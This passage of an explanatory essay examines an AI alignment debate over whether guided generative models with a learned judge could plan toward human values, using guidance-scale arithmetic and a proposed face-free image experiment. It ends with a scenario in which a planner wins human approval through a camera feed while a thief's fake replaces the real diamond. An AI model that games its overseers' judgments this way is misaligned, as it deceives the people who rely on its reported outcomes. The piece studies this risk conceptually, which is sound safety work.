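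### Planning with a prior and a judge

Grace's defenders also question whether planning requires maximisation. A guided diffusion model combines a prior with a judge, and it samples pictures instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. A planner could work the same way, with a generative model producing realistic futures and a learned judge of human values guiding it towards the good ones. Its target would again be $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$, with $x$ now standing for a plan and its results, and $y$ for "good". In image generation, making the generator larger and training it on more data has often improved the results without any change to the judge.

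Soares's supporters answer that guidance still optimises the judge's score, and that the prior merely restrains this optimisation. The results stay realistic because the method trades some quality for typicality, much as a penalty on drift does in reward-tuned models. This works well for faces because the training data contain many of them and users usually want an ordinary face. It works less well when users want something that nobody has done before.

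For example, suppose half of the plans from the prior are ordinary, and the judge gives each of them a 0.5 probability of being good. A new and excellent plan has a prior probability of one in a billion, and the judge gives it 0.99. At a guidance scale of 10, guidance multiplies the new plan's odds against the ordinary plans by about 930, the same factor as for the studio portrait of a corgi, but the ordinary plans together are still over 500,000 times as likely. The new plan only becomes as likely as all the ordinary ones together at a scale of about 29.

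A scale that high also favors other rare plans that the judge scores highly. If ten bad plans are each as rare as the excellent one, and the judge mistakenly gives them 0.99 as well, then at every scale the planner is ten times as likely to choose a bad plan as the excellent one. The prior can't separate them, because all eleven are equally rare. The planner's success then depends entirely on whether the judge is right about plans unlike any it has seen, which is the problem the prior was supposed to avoid.

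The planner's developers could instead change the prior by training the generative model on its own plans, so that new ideas gradually become less unusual. People do something similar when they imagine futures very different from the present. But if the judge selects those plans, its mistakes become more common in the prior too. Black and colleagues' generator learned to write misspelled numbers on its pictures in much this way. Retraining the judge at the same time would help only if someone could label the new plans correctly.

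A typical-looking plan can also have unusual results. If the generative model predicts consequences badly, the prior mostly keeps the plan's actions familiar but does little to keep its outcome safe.

### A generator that has never seen a face

One of Soares's supporters proposed a way to test this argument by training a diffusion model on all kinds of images except those containing faces, then guiding it with a face classifier. The supporter predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that the results would tend to be weird and nightmarish.

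If the prior gives faces a probability of zero, then the target $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ is also zero for every face, at any scale. Taken literally, this means guidance would only select the pictures without faces that the classifier scores as most face-like, perhaps the front of a car or an electrical socket. But a trained network doesn't reproduce its data exactly. This one would have been trained on hands, hair and the backs of heads, and could perhaps combine their textures into something like a face.

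Nobody appears to have published this experiment, and the closest results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' pattern-drawing networks were not trained on photographs, and most of their pictures were unrecognisable. Black and colleagues improved Stable Diffusion's pictures of dolphins on bikes, but that model could already draw dolphins and bikes, and they also changed its weights through further training. A face requires particular parts in a precise arrangement, and people notice small errors in it. The prediction is therefore probably right for an ordinary noise-aware classifier, but less certain for an adversarially robust one.

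The researchers would have to decide whether animals, dolls, statues and drawings count as faces, because a generator trained on thousands of monkey pictures would already have learned much of what a human face looks like. They would also need a second generator, trained on the same number of images with faces included and guided by the same classifier. Otherwise, bad results could mean that the classifier gives poor guidance on noisy drafts. Viewers should then say what the pictures show without being given a hint.

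Poor faces would be evidence against relying on guidance to reach good outcomes that are missing from the prior's training data. They wouldn't refute Grace, since her argument is about systems that have learned from examples of what they are supposed to produce. Convincing faces would suggest that a judge can supply much of what the prior lacks.

### Knowing what people value

Even if a score stayed accurate under any amount of optimisation, an AI system might not act on human values. Many alignment researchers expect a very capable system to understand what people want, just as it would understand chemistry, but they worry that this understanding won't determine what the system tries to do.

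A classifier can steer a generator away from a class that the generator is able to draw. The generator in the empty-lawn example could draw corgis, but the classifier's mistake still turned half of the samples into lawns. Grace's example doesn't have this problem, because a face generator's training directly rewards realistic faces.

Her argument still matters for one part of the problem, which is that developers who want to train a system to pursue human values need a good model of those values before the system becomes too powerful to correct. Participants in the debate disagree about whether earlier writers on AI risk doubted that such a model would arrive in time, or only that a system would care about it. If the first doubt was important, the success of learned generators is a reason for more optimism.

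Values are also harder to check than faces. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, and for most purposes that is all the picture needs to do. But a plan can look good to everyone who inspects it and still turn out badly. Suppose a system must keep a diamond safe, and people judge its work from a camera feed of the room. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, they will label the outcome a success. A model trained on such labels could reproduce human opinion exactly, yet it would not steer a planner toward keeping the real diamond rather than the fake.
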